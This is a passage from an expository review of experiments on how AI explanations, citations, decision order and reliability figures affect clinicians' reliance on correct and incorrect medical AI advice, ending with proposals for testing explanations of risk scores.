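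Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the altered set. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

The training and the freedom to ignore the chatbot evidently did not protect the doctors enough from its errors. The trial doesn't show whether explanations made the errors more persuasive, because it did not compare recommendations with and without explanations. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

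### Fluent explanations for the public and for doctors

Experiments by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, show the effect of the explanation itself more clearly. The researchers asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images with advice from an AI system, which was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the system's prediction and confidence, and some also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The table shows how much the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

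| Shown with the prediction | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Sentences from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations that helped most when the system was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. People followed the advice more but did not get better at recognising errors. The sentences still produced the largest overall gain (7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone) because the system was right ten times out of twelve. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right less than about 58% of the time, the sentences would do worse than the prediction alone.

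An image model made the predictions, and the language model GPT-4V wrote reasons to support them. In one case the image model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. This sounded convincing because asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma. A language model that turns SHAP values into prose could likewise add a convincing medical argument for a wrong prediction.

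Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without help, the physicians' first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and the system's suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever the form of explanation.

Press accounts interpret this differently. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians "caught AI errors" and did best with a prediction alone. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, also describes the physicians as resilient, but adds that they deferred more to the advice when they saw it before making their own judgement.

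The paper's figures support a narrower conclusion than either account. The physicians' steady accuracy doesn't show that they caught the system's errors. They were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so they could lose at most 11.5 points, while the public started at about 70%. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the system's wrong diagnosis has also followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same. It is also uncertain whether physicians did best without an explanation. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with the language model's sentences, but the difference was not statistically significant.

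The group compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task, which is fairer than comparing them with the public. The students were more likely than the physicians to be "deferential", meaning they gave right answers only when the system was right. This definition has a similar weakness, because the system was wrong on only two or three of each person's images. If physicians had ignored its advice and been right on 11.5% of those images, 69% to 78% of them would still have counted as deferential.

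The language model's explanations had one apparent benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. This could help in a clinic, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a specialist.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Explanations written in sentences also differ from one another. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats in a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of the formats below. The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

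| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a reason | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain, which was also significantly larger than the gain from the single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, whose wrong first choices radiologists followed at least twice as often as wrong advice with reasoning. They followed wrong advice about equally often with reasoning and with the single diagnosis.

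Some of the advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often when asked to reason step by step. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant effect when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. They point out that this restriction removes the cases where the advice made the most difference, so the size of the format's own effect remains uncertain.

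The radiologists don't seem to have relied heavily on the details of the reasoning. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its step-by-step explanation contained an error, they still gave the same diagnosis 94% of the time. They may have recognised the right answer or reached it without help. The experiment did not record their opinion before they saw the advice, so "followed" means only that their answer matched GPT-4's.

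A step-by-step explanation can help a radiologist check a diagnosis by listing findings to compare with the scan, even if the explanation doesn't reflect how the model reached the diagnosis. Like fact-checking, such a comparison can't confirm a predicted risk.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw advice from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then gives an answer with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, read CORA's answer and judged whether each cited source supported it. They could then change their own answer.

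Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers the questions on which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
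| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA's wrong one. Relying on apparent support was generally reasonable. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support in at least one citation, and 66% of the time otherwise. But apparent support misled physicians in the cases where they most needed a warning that CORA was wrong.

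The study can't establish that the citations caused the switches, because the researchers did not randomly assign the citations. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support in the source. The second row of the table also contains only 48 decisions.

The result is still a reason for caution about the trial of atomic fact-checking, in which links to guidelines greatly increased trust. A linked passage can be accurate and relevant without settling the question, and a hurried reader may not notice that it doesn't.

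### Deciding before seeing the advice

Hospitals can try to reduce automation bias by changing when advice appears. Xu and colleagues had some participants make a diagnosis before seeing the system's suggestion and showed it to others at the start. Among physicians who saw the language model's explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice.

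Clinicians benefit less from good advice if they decide before seeing it. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Both findings are consistent with early advice having more influence, whether it is right or wrong. In the dermatology experiments, final accuracy across all images was about the same whether participants decided first or saw the advice first.

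The best order may therefore depend on the task. A doctor estimating the risk of death on a ward round can write down her own figure before opening the prediction, then recheck the chart if the two differ widely. But an alert about a patient nobody is watching is only useful if it comes before the doctor's own assessment.

### Showing where the system tends to be wrong

SHAP and attention maps are meant to show what went into a prediction. People deciding whether to follow the prediction may be helped more by knowing how often the system has been right in similar cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 272 US adults who were not clinicians. The participants judged whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year from facts such as age, education and occupation.

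The researchers produced the similar-cases figure as follows:

1. They trained a model to predict income. It was right about 80% of the time on new people.
2. They trained a decision tree to predict when that model would be right or wrong.
3. Each branch of the tree ended in a group of similar people, and the researchers calculated the model's accuracy within each group.
4. Participants saw the accuracy for the relevant group beside each prediction, along with the overall figure of 80%.

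Everyone made 40 decisions, and the model was wrong in eight of them.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy in similar cases | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The overall accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it could not help participants choose which predictions to reject. Accuracy in similar cases and the model's confidence did vary, and participants who saw a low figure beside a wrong prediction were less likely to follow it than people who saw only the prediction.

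When the model was wrong but the reliability figure was high, participants were *more* likely to follow the model's advice. The researchers had deliberately made the figure misleading in half of the wrong cases, so the experiment shows the effects of both accurate and misleading figures. A reliability figure can improve decisions only as far as it is accurate, and the decision tree was only 66% accurate at predicting the model's mistakes.

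When the AI was wrong but confident in the experiment, people who saw the similar-cases figure followed its advice slightly less often than people who saw the model's confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups followed the wrong advice more often than people who saw neither figure. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) applies these results to physicians and describes the similar-cases figure as especially valuable in such cases, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

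A hospital would have to adapt the idea for a risk model, because a prediction of 30% is not simply right or wrong for one patient. It could show doctors what happened to similar patients with similar predictions. Suppose the model predicted a risk of about 30% for 150 past patients transferred from nursing homes, and 18 of them died. The observed rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 18%, so a doctor would have good reason to doubt a 30% prediction for the next similar patient. A SHAP chart could represent the model faithfully without revealing this problem. The method needs enough past patients in each group, and it can mislead if care or record-keeping has changed since those patients were treated.

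### Testing this with risk scores

The experiments on text advice apply best to chatbots that give a risk with written reasons, because doctors would be reading the same kind of prose. The imaging studies are weaker evidence about highlighted notes. Doctors can read a highlighted phrase more easily than a heat map, but they may find a wrong risk harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis. A radiologist can see that a scan doesn't fit the suggested disease, but a doctor can't tell by looking at a patient whether the true risk is 12% or 30%.

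The measure from the ultrasound study doesn't work for risk scores, because one patient's outcome can't show whether a predicted risk was right. Suppose the true risk of death is 30%, the model predicts 30% and a doctor estimates 10%. The doctor's estimate is closer to the outcome for each patient who survives, so the measure would count moving towards the model as over-reliance in 70% of cases, even though the model was exactly right. The Brier score, averaged over many patients, ranks the two correctly, at 0.21 for the model and 0.25 for the doctor (lower is better).

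Researchers would need fewer patient outcomes if they planted errors in the model's inputs. They could take a well-calibrated model and give it an outdated lactate result for some patients. Running the model again with the current result would show which predictions were wrong and by how much. The researchers could then randomly assign clinicians to see the prediction with or without SHAP values, and test whether the explanation helped them find the outdated entry.

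Research on treatment has already used parts of this design. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), physicians assessed six simulated intensive care patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and blood pressure drugs, with AI advice that was safe in some cases and unsafe in others. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), researchers shuffled the contributions of different factors to a recommended insulin dose, and experts checked that the shuffled explanations were not plausible by chance. Clinicians then saw these faulty explanations without being told they had been altered. If shuffled SHAP values raised clinicians' trust in a risk model, and their reliance on it, as much as the real values did, the content of the explanation could not be the reason.

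Studies should also plant errors that no highlighted word would reveal. For example, if the model gives too much weight to a correct, current lactate result, the explanation will highlight a medically sensible fact, and checking that fact won't show that the predicted risk is too high.
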